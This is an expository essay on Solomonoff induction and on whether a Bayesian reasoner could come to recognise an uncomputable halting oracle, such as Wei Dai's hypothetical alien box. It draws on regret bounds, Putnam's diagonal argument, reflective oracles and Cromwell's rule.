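The claim about pure chance is the weak part of the AI's verdict. Suppose the scientists feed programs to the box in a fixed order, and k of the first N programs eventually stop. A program given k can run all N side by side until k have stopped, then print green for those and red for the rest. These are exactly the colours a true oracle would show, because none of the remaining programs will ever stop.

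After a year, N is 8,760, and it takes about 30 bits to write down N and k. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, the prior probability of the year's answers is at least 2^-530, compared with 2^-8,760 if the box were tossing coins. A Solomonoff reasoner would therefore conclude that the box is not guessing. It would explain the answers with programs like this one, leaving only the value of k to luck. But each such program holds only enough information for its first N answers, so the reasoner must keep switching to longer programs, and the number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Such programs can also take an extremely long time to run, but the Solomonoff prior does not depend on running time.

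### Competing with every computable reasoner

The argument resumed four years later, when Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, agreed with the AI researcher Abram Demski that a universal prior should allow for an uncomputable universe. Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior is meant to beat any computable probability distribution over the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. The mixture already includes any reasoning that a computer could carry out, even reasoning about halting oracles.

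A short proof supports this reply. If a predictor gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, its log loss on that bit is −log2 p. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when p is 1. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so losses add, and the total loss on a string x is −log2 of the probability the predictor gave to all of x.

Take any rival predictor i in the mixture, with weight w(i). M(x) is a sum of terms, one of which is w(i) × h_i(x), and none of the other terms is negative. So:

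M(x) ≥ w(i) × h_i(x)

Taking −log2 of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 h_i(x) − log2 w(i)

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the rival's. Regret is the difference between them, so the mixture's regret is at most −log2 w(i). This bound holds whether x comes from a computable process, a halting oracle or an adversary.

If a rival has a weight of 2^-100, for example, the mixture can never fall more than 100 bits behind it. Each time the rival gives the correct bit a probability of 99% and the mixture gives it 50%, the gap grows by about 0.99 bits, so this can happen at most 101 times unless the mixture gains on the rival elsewhere. Over a million observations, the average extra loss per observation is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit. The bound is weaker for complicated rivals. If writing down a person's whole way of thinking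 takes a billion bits, the bound allows the mixture to fall a billion bits behind that person.

Sterkenburg distinguishes reliable universal predictors from optimal ones. A reliable predictor converges to the truth whenever a computable process generates the data, but this guarantee doesn't apply if the world is uncomputable. An optimal predictor does about as well as any available method in every world. He compares optimality to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which conceded that induction might fail but tried to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible. The regret bound is somewhat weaker than what Reichenbach sought, because it limits total loss but doesn't guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge on every sequence where some rival's do.

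### When the score counts errors or money

Dai objected that the result depends on how we score predictions. He imagined a being with a hypercomputer who simulates the Solomonoff predictor and always makes the next bit the opposite of the one it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program that always predicts 0 is right infinitely often, because a long run of 1s would lead the predictor to predict another 1, and the being would then output a 0. If we count correct guesses, this program beats the predictor by an infinite margin.

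Yudkowsky answered that the elegant proofs use log loss, and that the predictor does fine on this measure. He expected its probabilities to approach 50%, so that it would lose only a finite amount to someone who treated the sequence as coin tosses. The bound confirms this. If the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 1/32, the predictor can lose at most 5 bits to it in total. So although the predictor gets every bit wrong, it can give the actual bit a probability of 40% or less at most 15 times.

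Yudkowsky then asked whether such failures occur without a superintelligent adversary, and Dai offered a betting game based on busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number that any program of length n can print before stopping, and it eventually outgrows every function that a program can calculate. The game uses a sequence of BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on. In each round, the player can either take a sure payment of 2^-100 or bet that the next bit is 0, which pays 1 if correct and nothing otherwise.

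After the first few runs, a person has no realistic chance of guessing where the next 0 will come, and Dai argues that the best computable strategy is always to take the sure payment. The Solomonoff predictor, however, gives 0 a probability above 2^-100 in rounds that are easy to describe, such as the one at exactly twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and loses the sure payment. This happens after every run, so the lost payments add up without limit. The log-loss bound still holds, because an unwarranted probability of about 2^-100 adds almost nothing to the log loss, but the game shows that such a bound on prediction error doesn't by itself guarantee good actions.

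### Two devices that print the same digits

In an uncomputable world, many useful predictions are about how things are connected. Chaitin's constant is the probability that a universal machine halts when each bit of its program is chosen by a fair coin toss. Its first n binary digits are enough to determine whether each program of up to n bits halts. These digits are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of them.

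Suppose one device prints the digits of Chaitin's constant one at a time, and a second device repeats each digit a minute later. No computable method can predict the first device's digits much better than guessing. But an observer would eventually notice that the second device copies the first. The Solomonoff predictor should learn this too, because a short program can treat the first device's digits as random and predict that the second will repeat them.

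The regret bound doesn't quite prove this. It limits the predictor's total loss across both devices, so it doesn't rule out that the predictor stays unsure about the copies and makes up the loss on the originals. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) settled the question after experts had failed to do so for six years. It proves that if every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, the predictor's probability for the correct even bit goes to 1, whatever the odd bits are. The same holds for the bits predicted by any computable rule that predicts some bits, abstains on the rest and is never wrong.

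The theorem applies only to a normalised version of the predictor, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 are rescaled at each step to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Lattimore and colleagues show that the predictor can then fail even on the simple copying pattern. This surprised them, because other results about Solomonoff's method don't depend on normalisation.

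Their proof also relied on an unpublished result they knew from private communication. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that they could not find a public version of that result, and they prove new bounds by a different method. If a k-bit program can check the pattern, the sum of the squared errors on the bits the pattern fixes is finite, so the errors go to zero. But their bound on that sum is exponential in k, and for some computable patterns the plain sum of the errors grows without bound, though very slowly. When the whole sequence is computable and has a k-bit description, the sum of the errors is at most about 0.7k plus a constant. Learning a pattern inside an uncomputable sequence can therefore be much slower than learning a fully computable sequence.

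A noisy copy is harder to analyse. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether their theorem extends to random patterns, such as a second device that gets one digit in ten wrong. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) answers the question for a predictor that consults a special randomised oracle, but not for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor.

The aliens' box can serve as the first device, and later discoveries as the second. The scientists give the box a program, record the colour of the lamp, and sometimes learn the answer independently, because the program stops or a mathematician proves that it never will. After enough checks, a Solomonoff reasoner would expect the next discovery to match the lamp. If the lamp showed red for the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the reasoner would expect nobody to find one. This expectation seems a good enough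 reason to let people buy the boxes, so Dai's AI is more stubborn than its prior requires.

### Predicting well without believing in the oracle

This reasoner would still not believe that the box is a halting oracle. Its hypotheses assign probabilities only to observations, so they can imply that the lamp will agree with whatever people later discover, but not that it is also right about programs for which nobody will ever discover whether they halt. In the 2009 thread, Demski said he wanted a prior without this limitation, one that would explicitly recognize a halting oracle when there is sufficient evidence for one.

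*Excluding the Supernatural* similarly argued that each irreducible god has a reducible model with the same predicted behaviour. A program in the mixture can match the predictions of a scientist who believes in the oracle, without giving any probability to what the scientist believes. This difference never affects a machine that only predicts, but it could matter to one whose goals refer to the facts themselves, such as one ordered to switch on only those programs that will run forever.

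The reasoner may also be unable to discover its own limitation. According to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, an agent that maximises expected utility with a universal prior based on Turing machines could not realise that the prior is wrong, although humans have come to suspect it. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't remove this worry, because the regret bound only compares predictions and doesn't establish whether an agent can revise its own prior.

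The bound also applies only to rivals in the mixture. Someone who knew Chaitin's constant in advance would gain about one bit on the Solomonoff predictor with every digit, without limit. Dai wondered about a person who augments himself with uncomputable physics and can then "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". The predictor can learn to use the output of that person's device if it can see it, but it has no such protection against a rival whose oracle is private.

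Demski also raised the difficulty that some other uncomputable distributions dominate Solomonoff's. This means they give every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's gives it, so they inherit its guarantee against computable rivals. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that the Solomonoff prior competes well with computable reasoners, but not that it is the only prior worth using.

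### The predictor is uncomputable too

The most serious problem for Yudkowsky's reply is that no computer can run the predictor it defends. A 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic explains why. Putnam took Carnap's aim to be the design of a "universal learning machine", as Sterkenburg (2018) calls it in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam required such a machine to be computable and to detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

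For every computable predictor, there is an infinite computable sequence on which it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's next prediction and printing the bit with the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Dai's adversary used the same method, but needed a hypercomputer rather than an ordinary computer because the Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable.

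A program can defeat Laplace's rule of succession by always printing the bit to which the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 when the two are equal. After n bits, m of them 1s, the rule gives the next bit a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. This probability starts at one half, so the program prints 0. It then falls to one third, so the program prints 1. The probability returns to one half, the program prints 0, the probability falls to two fifths, and the program prints 1. The resulting sequence is 010101…, which most people would work out within a few seconds. A more sophisticated predictor would learn this sequence, but there would be a more complicated one that it couldn't learn.

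The Solomonoff predictor learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. Leike and Hutter examined how well a program can approximate it. A program can estimate M(x), the probability the predictor assigns to sequences that begin with x, by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight once it has printed x. This gives a lower limit that improves over time. But the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising. If the current estimates are 0.03 and 0.04, the prediction is 75%. If the lower limit for M(x) later rises to 0.06 and the one for M(x1) doesn't change, the prediction drops to 50%. The predictions eventually converge to the correct value, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

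Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the predictions with lower bounds that rise toward them. If one could, we could use it to construct another sequence that defeats the predictor. We print 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of the next 1 exceeds one half, then print a 0, and repeat the procedure forever. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the predictor would have to learn it. The whole sequence is computable too, but the predictor gives every 0 a probability below one half, which contradicts its ability to learn every computable sequence.

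Sterkenburg says that Putnam's argument still applies if we widen the class of permitted methods to include those whose estimates merely converge. A halting oracle then helps construct the defeating sequence, and the same happens at every higher level. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. Dai makes a very similar complaint, that a stronger computer only moves the problem up a level.

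### Approximations that never agree

Any usable approximation has to stop calculating and output a probability. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth points out that, as a consequence, every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some infinite sequence that a program can print. So even if the world is computable, a real AI built to approximate Solomonoff's method may have given it a probability of zero.

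Neth's dilemma between convergence and computability arises because different approximations fail on different sequences. Suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Against this prior, Putnam's construction produces an endless row of 0s, to which the prior gives a probability of zero. A second prior puts half its probability on the endless row of 0s and half on the fair coin. After 20 zeros, the second prior gives odds of about a million to one that all the remaining bits will be 0, while the first still gives this a probability of zero. More zeros widen the gap, although both reasoners see the same data and update correctly.

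Full Solomonoff priors on different machines avoid this because they agree about which events have zero probability. When two priors don't agree about this, a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, cited by Neth, implies that at least one of them must give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement. Requiring all acceptable approximations to assign zero probability to the same events would exclude some computable worlds in advance, because every computable prior assigns zero probability to some computable sequence. The Solomonoff prior was supposed to avoid such exclusions.

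Sterkenburg also doubts that the Solomonoff predictor can serve as a gold standard for AI researchers to approach. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's method therefore rules out no computable predictor, and following it means giving up the one property that made the method special. Sterkenburg thinks researchers would do better to study the assumptions behind their own learning methods and where those assumptions are appropriate.

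His criticism seems right about universality, but a real AI can keep a limited version of Yudkowsky's guarantee. The regret bound holds for a mixture over any list of predictors. If the list is finite and every predictor on it is computable, the mixture is also computable. With 1,000 predictors of equal weight, the mixture never falls more than 10 bits behind the best of them, in any world. Such an AI could learn to rely on the aliens' box if one of its predictors did so, but someone would have to think of including that predictor.

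## Priors that give uncomputable hypotheses positive weight

A mixture can include any predictor, computable or not. The Solomonoff prior gives the halting oracle zero weight only because its list of hypotheses omits the oracle, and a longer list could include it. The only real limit is that at most countably many hypotheses can have positive priors at once.

### How many hypotheses a prior can cover

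The priors of mutually exclusive hypotheses add up to at most 1. Fewer than n of them can therefore have a prior above 1/n, since n such priors would add up to more than 1. Every positive prior is above 1/n for some whole number n, so we can number all the hypotheses that have one, starting with any above 1/2 (at most one), then any others above 1/3 (at most two in all), and so on. The hypotheses with positive priors are therefore countable.

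Some collections of hypotheses are too large for a prior to give every member positive probability. A constant of nature could have any infinite string of binary digits, and Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list contains every such string. Any prior must therefore give zero probability to nearly all exact values of the constant, though it can still give every range of values a positive probability.

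Hypotheses that someone can write down are countable, because each is a finite string of symbols and we can number the strings in order of length. A prior could give 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on. "This box is a halting oracle" is on the list, so it gets a positive prior even though no program can calculate what it predicts.

Adding the oracle hypothesis to the Solomonoff prior can worsen its predictions only slightly. Suppose a new mixture gives the oracle hypothesis a weight of 2^-20 and the old mixture the rest. The proof of the regret bound used only the weights, so the bound also holds for uncomputable hypotheses. The new mixture can therefore fall at most 20 bits behind someone who was certain from the start that the box is an oracle, and at most −log2(1 − 2^-20), or roughly 0.0000014, bits behind the old mixture.

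Giving the oracle hypothesis positive weight makes a prior harder to approximate. A program can approximate the Solomonoff mixture from below, but it can't do the same for the oracle hypothesis, which gives "the lamp shows red for program p" a probability of 1 only if p runs forever. The best a program can do is guess that p runs forever and change the guess if it sees p stop. The guess is eventually correct, but there is no general way to tell whether it will still change. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can approximate it in this weaker way.

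### From oracle machines to set theory

Adding hypotheses one at a time is unsystematic, so several writers have looked for a richer language that can express all of them. The smallest extension lets programs consult a halting oracle. These programs are still finite texts, so they can have weights of 2^-length, and a short one can reproduce the lamp's behavior by asking the oracle about each program in turn. But as Dai pointed out, the same problem recurs for hypotheses that require a stronger oracle.

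Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* includes the same sequences without an oracle by relaxing the rules about output. In the usual theory, a machine can't change a bit after printing it. Schmidhuber's general machines can, and they run forever. They describe a sequence if each of its bits changes only finitely many times. One of them can reproduce the lamp by writing "red" for every program, running all the programs side by side, and changing an entry to "green" when its program stops. Each entry changes at most once, so the whole list settles. Schmidhuber gives the example of a universe whose apparent noise is exactly this sequence. By a theorem of Joseph Shoenfield, such machines can settle on exactly the sequences that an ordinary program with a halting oracle can print.

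Building a prior from these machines is harder than building one from ordinary machines, because some of their programs never settle on an output. One probability measure dominates another if it always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns. Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no limit-computable measure dominates all the others. A mixture of all the limit-computable measures exists, but it isn't limit-computable itself.

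Schmidhuber's compromise is a machine that can edit its output only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order. The output of every program on this machine eventually settles, and the prior obtained by running random programs on it dominates Solomonoff's. If red is written as 0 and green as 1, the lamp program follows the rule because it only changes 0s to 1s, so the infinite list of correct colours has a positive prior. If the two symbols are swapped, the program would have to change 1s to 0s, which is not allowed. No other program can produce the list either, so the same lamp gets a prior of zero. Whether this prior gives the oracle positive weight therefore depends on how the reasoner encodes the colours.

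Schmidhuber doesn't think our universe requires a prior that gives uncomputable hypotheses positive weight. He thinks the most plausible prior for our world is perhaps a "speed prior", which favours what a computer can produce quickly. He therefore predicts that seemingly random events, such as radioactive decay, follow from a short and fast program.

Dai tried to cover the whole hierarchy of oracles at once by measuring complexity in the language of formal set theory. Each description of an object adds n^-l to the object's weight, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the description. With 16 symbols, for example, a description 50 symbols long adds 16^-50, or 2^-200. Set theory can describe the halting oracle, the oracle for machines that have one, and every later level of the hierarchy, so they all get positive weight. But Dai soon found that his prior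 excludes a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true.

His prior also has weights that nobody knows. A commenter on Dai's later post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description should count towards 0 if the claim is true and towards 1 if false. He saw this as the same kind of problem as using the uncomputable Solomonoff prior, and hoped that a general theory of uncertainty about mathematics would solve both. His answer assumes that the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or definitely false, which some philosophers of mathematics deny.

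### Probabilities for sentences

A prior can also assign probabilities directly to sentences. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) does this for higher-order logic, a formal language rich enough for ordinary mathematics. "For every program, the lamp shows green if and only if the program stops" is a single sentence in this language, so it can have a probability.

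One of their conditions, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires possible sentences to have probabilities above zero. Another, named after Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of a general claim of the form "every x has property F" to equal the limit of the probability that the first n named things all have F, as n grows.

Together, the conditions let a reasoner learn a general claim from its instances. Write S for the claim and S_n for its first n instances. Since S implies S_n, Bayes' rule gives:

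P(S | S_n) = P(S) / P(S_n)

Under Gaifman's condition, P(S_n) falls towards P(S) as n grows, so the ratio P(S)/P(S_n) rises towards 1 if P(S) is above zero. If the claim about the lamp has a prior of 0.001, its probability reaches 50% when P(S_n) has fallen to 0.002, and 99% when P(S_n) has fallen to 0.00101. If P(S) is zero, the ratio stays at zero as long as P(S_n) is positive.

The strongest form of Cournot's condition requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some possible interpretation, and Hutter and colleagues show that this form is inconsistent with Gaifman's condition. If a language has a name for only one box, Gaifman's condition gives "every box is honest" the same probability as "the named box is honest". The sentence "the named box is honest but some other box is not" therefore gets probability zero, even though it could be true. The paper also constructs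 priors that satisfy both Gaifman's condition and a weaker version of Cournot's.

These priors are far beyond what a computer can calculate. Suppose one of them gives the axioms of arithmetic a probability of 1, and its language has a name for every whole number. If a program runs forever, the axioms prove that it hasn't stopped after one step, after two steps, and so on, so each of these statements has a probability of 1. Under Gaifman's condition, "it never stops" must also have a probability of 1. The prior therefore contains the solution to the halting problem before the reasoner has seen the aliens' box.

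Demski later proposed a prior over logical theories that avoids this. It draws random sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, and keeps each sentence that doesn't contradict those already kept. Any consistent sentence might be drawn first, so every consistent sentence has positive probability, including some false ones. For example, if a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, "this program stops" is false but consistent, so it has positive probability. This prior satisfies the strong form of Cournot's condition, so it has to violate Gaifman's, and it can leave the question about the lamp uncertain however many correct answers come in.

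### The arguments from Tarski and Berry

Each of Dai's constructions excluded something he could describe, and he came to suspect that every formal prior would do the same. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives two arguments for this.

The first uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it weren't. A device that correctly judges every sentence of the language therefore has no description in that language. A prior that weights descriptions in the language gives such a device zero probability, but Dai thinks we would give aliens who claimed to have one a small chance of telling the truth.

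One commenter replied that such a device is inconceivable, so its prior probability should be zero. If the device is part of the universe and judges every statement about the universe, someone can ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct. Dai answered that his device judges only sentences in one fixed logic, which can't express that question. Describing a universe that contains the device requires a richer language, but such a universe isn't contradictory.

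Another comment attributed the problem to formal languages in general, because no language in any collection can define truth for all the languages in that collection. Dai agreed that the problem isn't limited to induction. He still wanted either a method that gives such devices a positive prior for every formal language or a good reason to assign them a prior of zero, but he had neither.

The second argument resembles the paradox of "the smallest integer not definable in under a given number of words", a phrase that seems to define that integer in very few words. Suppose a prior gives each whole number k a probability of 2^-k. The smallest number with a probability below 2^-1,000,000 is 1,000,001. That number takes only about 20 bits to write, so a prior that favours short descriptions shouldn't penalise it by a million bits.

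We could easily repair this prior, but Dai's recipe works against any replacement. In Donald Knuth's notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the 3 below it. For any prior P, let x be the smallest integer with P(x) < 1/3^^^3. That definition of x is short, so x deserves a much higher prior than P gives it.

A commenter objected that the description of x has to include a description of P, which might be long. This matters only if the description of P is astronomically long. If P takes 10,000 bits to define, x takes perhaps 10,100, and 2^-10,100 is still vastly more than 1/3^^^3.

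A better objection is that nobody can calculate x from the description. Finding x requires the values of P, and the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so x may have no short program. Dai replied that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The objection therefore works as a defense of Solomonoff's prior against the paradox only if no such device exists, which was the question at issue.

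Demski questioned whether description length alone should determine a prior. In the 2009 thread, Dai answered with a version of the argument that doesn't depend on length. For each n, let x_n be the first object with P(x_n) < 1/3^^^n. A new prior P' gives x_n a probability of 1/3^n and scales down the rest of P to make room. For n = 2, P' gives x_2 a probability of 1/9, while P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion, a ratio of more than 800 billion. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P doesn't dominate P'. P' can be defined in a language at most one level above the language of P, in a hierarchy where each language defines truth for the ones below it.

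Dai's arguments show that each formal prior omits some hypothesis, but not that all formal priors omit the same one. Anyone who can describe the missing device can add it to the prior with a small weight, as with the box, and then look for the next omission. So the arguments rule out a final, complete prior, but they give no reason to leave out any particular device. They are a more serious problem for an AI that has to keep the language it started with.

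### A class that contains its own mixture

The mixture of computable predictors is not itself computable, so a reasoner who uses it can't give positive weight to another reasoner of the same kind. This matters when two such reasoners try to predict each other. A reflective oracle, introduced in 2015, solves this problem by answering questions about programs that can themselves call the oracle.

Each question specifies a program, which may toss coins, and a threshold p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program prints 1 with a probability above p, and "no" if it prints 0 with a probability above 1 − p. In all other cases it can give either answer, or choose one at random.

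The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If its probability of printing 1 were above one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes", and the program would always print 0. If the probability were below one half, the oracle would have to answer "no", and the program would always print 1. The only consistent probability is exactly one half, where the oracle can answer "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Contrary, the program that defeats every halting checker, therefore doesn't produce a contradiction here.

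*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to solve a game theory problem. Bayesian players in a long game learn to predict one another if each gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. But those strategies are themselves best responses to the others' beliefs, so a suitable class of strategies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The paper constructs a class that contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the class, a strategy that is optimal under that prior. The class also contains a mixture that dominates every member.

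One reflective oracle is limit-computable, so the strategies are too, and a real computer could approximate them arbitrarily closely without knowing how close it had come. This doesn't conflict with Hutter's proof that no limit-computable measure dominates all the others, because the new class contains only some of the limit-computable measures. Leike gave an earlier version of the result in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). He also proved that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent that chooses actions with a prior like Solomonoff's, is not limit-computable, but that agents that come within any fixed margin of its performance are. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 conference paper behind this work did not state or prove the solution to the original game-theory problem fully correctly, and that their paper does.

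A reflective oracle doesn't have to solve the halting problem. If a program runs forever without printing anything, neither rule applies, and the oracle can return any answer. So the class may still leave out the aliens' lamp. Reflective oracles help a reasoner that has to predict others like itself, but someone who wants a positive prior for the box still has to add it by hand or use one of the richer languages.

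### Twenty bits against the aliens' box

Suppose an AI gives a prior of 2^-20, about one in a million, to the hypothesis that the box is a halting oracle. Scientists test the box only on programs whose behaviour they already know, half of which halt. An oracle would answer correctly every time. If the box tosses coins instead, each answer has a one-half chance of being correct, so the probability of N correct answers in a row is 2^-N.

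A third hypothesis is that the box is an impostor that somehow runs each program for up to 3^^^3 steps within the hour and shows red if the program hasn't stopped within that limit. This hypothesis is computable because the limit is finite, and the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise long running times. Suppose the impostor has a prior of 2^-22 and coincidence has the remaining probability. The table shows how the probabilities change as the correct answers come in.

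| Correct answers | Coincidence | Halting oracle | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 79.9% | 20.0% |
| 40 | 0.0001% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

Each correct answer halves the odds of coincidence relative to the oracle, so after 20 answers the two are equally probable. The impostor gives the same answers as the oracle, so its odds relative to the oracle stay at 1 to 4 however long the scientists continue. If the impostor's prior had been 2^-18, it would have stayed four times as probable as the oracle.

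The scientists can eliminate this impostor with a program that counts to 3^^^3 and then stops. They know what the program does, so they don't have to run it to know that it will stop. An oracle would show green and the impostor would show red. But an impostor with a higher limit would also show green, and a higher limit may take only another bit or two to describe. Any finite set of correct answers is consistent with some computable impostor, because a limit can be larger than the running times of all the tested programs that stop.

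In principle, if the box answers correctly forever, the oracle hypothesis still ends up more probable than all its computable rivals combined. No computable hypothesis gives positive probability to the whole infinite list of correct colours, so the rivals' combined share falls towards zero, though the fall can be extremely slow. If the scientists go through all programs in order of length, the box reaches only programs of about 13 bits in its first year. Those that stop almost certainly do so within 3^^^3 steps, so the year's answers would give no evidence against the first impostor.

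Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real AI can't update on answers that nobody has checked. When the lamp shows red for an unfamiliar program, the oracle hypothesis gave red a probability of either 1 or 0, but the AI doesn't know which. Dai suggested in 2009 that uncomputable probabilities can guide decisions anyway. Suppose someone believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), and a person can see that the bet is worth taking without calculating either number. An agent could act on any such comparison that it can prove. Dai acknowledged that many choices would have no such proof, and that he had no theory for those cases.

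### Whether anyone can test the claim

Dai's description of the aliens' box immediately raised practical questions about how to test it. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Finney (2005) asked what would follow if P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but the aliens might have found a way to solve such problems quickly. An ordinary fast computer could then pass many of the tests whose answers people can check.

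In his reply, Dai proposed settling the question by asking the box whether a program that searches for a proof of P = NP ever stops. He also suggested making hard problems with known answers. For example, the scientists could choose a route and then design a map on which that route is the shortest way to visit every city. Correct answers to such problems would rule out a slow computer, but not the fast one that worried Finney, which could also solve them.

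Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, ask what a computer could establish with unlimited time. The computer reads observations one by one and repeatedly outputs a verdict on a hypothesis. To refute the hypothesis with certainty, the computer must eventually reject it for good if it is false and never reject it if it is true. Refutation in the limit is a weaker standard. The verdict must settle on "false" if and only if the hypothesis is false, but the computer may output "false" from time to time for a true hypothesis. Verification in the limit is the same standard with "true" and "false" swapped.

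The claim about the lamp passes only one of these tests. Running the programs can expose a mistaken red but never a mistaken green. Still, a computer can run every program and track the first green one that hasn't yet stopped, outputting "false" while it waits. When that program stops, the computer outputs "true" once and moves on to the next green one. If a red program ever stops, it outputs "false" from then on. If the lamp is right, every green program eventually stops, so the computer keeps returning to "true". If the lamp is wrong, the output settles on "false", which refutes the claim in the limit.

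Kelly and Schulte prove that no computer can verify the claim in the limit. If one could, a program could use it to calculate the colours. The program would try every possible sequence of reds and greens and discard each one on which the verdict returned to "false" after a certain point. Only the correct colours would survive, so the halting problem would be solvable. A computer that refuted the claim with certainty would lead to the same contradiction.

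The difficulty arises partly because the lamp has only two colours. Suppose the box instead gave the exact number of steps after which each program stops, or showed red if it never does. A computer could check any number by running the program for that many steps, and if a program marked red did stop, the computer would eventually discover this by running it. It could therefore refute with certainty the claim that the box is always right, if that claim were false, although nobody could calculate what a genuine box would answer. Kelly and Schulte use a similar device to construct a hypothesis that a computer can refute with certainty if it is false, even though no arithmetically definable oracle on Dai's ladder could compute the hypothesis's predictions.

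Kelly and Schulte present this as a problem for Bayesians. Bayes' rule requires the probability of a hypothesis to fall to zero as soon as the data contradict it. If the improved box shows red for a program that will stop in a billion years, the probability would have to fall to zero immediately, so the Bayesian would have to know already that the program will stop. The computer that refutes the claim only has to keep running the program until it stops. For the hypothesis that Kelly and Schulte construct, the computer always reaches the right verdict, but no Bayesian whose probabilities can be defined in arithmetic is sure to approach it on every possible sequence of data.

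A Bayesian could answer that every Bayesian reasoner is certain, by its own prior, to succeed, because it gives a probability of 1 to the set of data sequences on which its verdicts approach the truth. Kelly and Schulte state this fact in their notes. They leave the reader to decide whether demanding success on every sequence is too strict or settling for probability 1 is too lenient.

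## What a prior of zero does to learning

A Bayesian who is content to succeed with probability 1 can ignore possibilities with a prior of zero. This is harmless if they are all false, but Glomerulus's warning about irreducible things concerned the case where one of these possibilities is true.

### Why zero stays zero

Write H for a hypothesis and E for a body of evidence. H and E can't both be true with a higher probability than H alone, so if P(E) is above zero:

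P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right side of Bayes' theorem is zero, so P(H | E) is zero too. Pruss (2021) gives this proof and notes that the only exception is evidence that itself had a probability of zero. More evidence doesn't help, because each update starts from the previous posterior, which is already zero.

The statistician Dennis Lindley drew a rule from this, which he named Cromwell's rule. It forbids assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical falsehoods and logical truths. A prior of 1 is the same mistake as a prior of 0 because it gives the hypothesis's negation a prior of 0. The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, asking its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million,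 for the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise you would be unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

Suppose each astronaut's sample is independent evidence and 1,000 times more probable if the moon is cheese than if it isn't. From a prior of one in a million, two samples make the odds even, and four make them about a million to one in favour of cheese. A reasoner with a prior of zero would have to explain all the samples some other way, such as a prank by the space agency, and would grow more confident in that explanation with each new sample.

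Evidence can also produce a zero. Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one double-headed coin, picks one and starts tossing it. Ann thinks each coin is equally likely, so she gives the double-headed coin a prior of 1/3. After three heads her probability is 80%, and after ten it is 99.8%. Ben assumes the stranger picked a fair coin, so his probability for the double-headed coin starts at zero and is still zero after a thousand heads. But if the eleventh toss comes up tails, Ann's probability also drops to zero, and no later run of heads can raise it.

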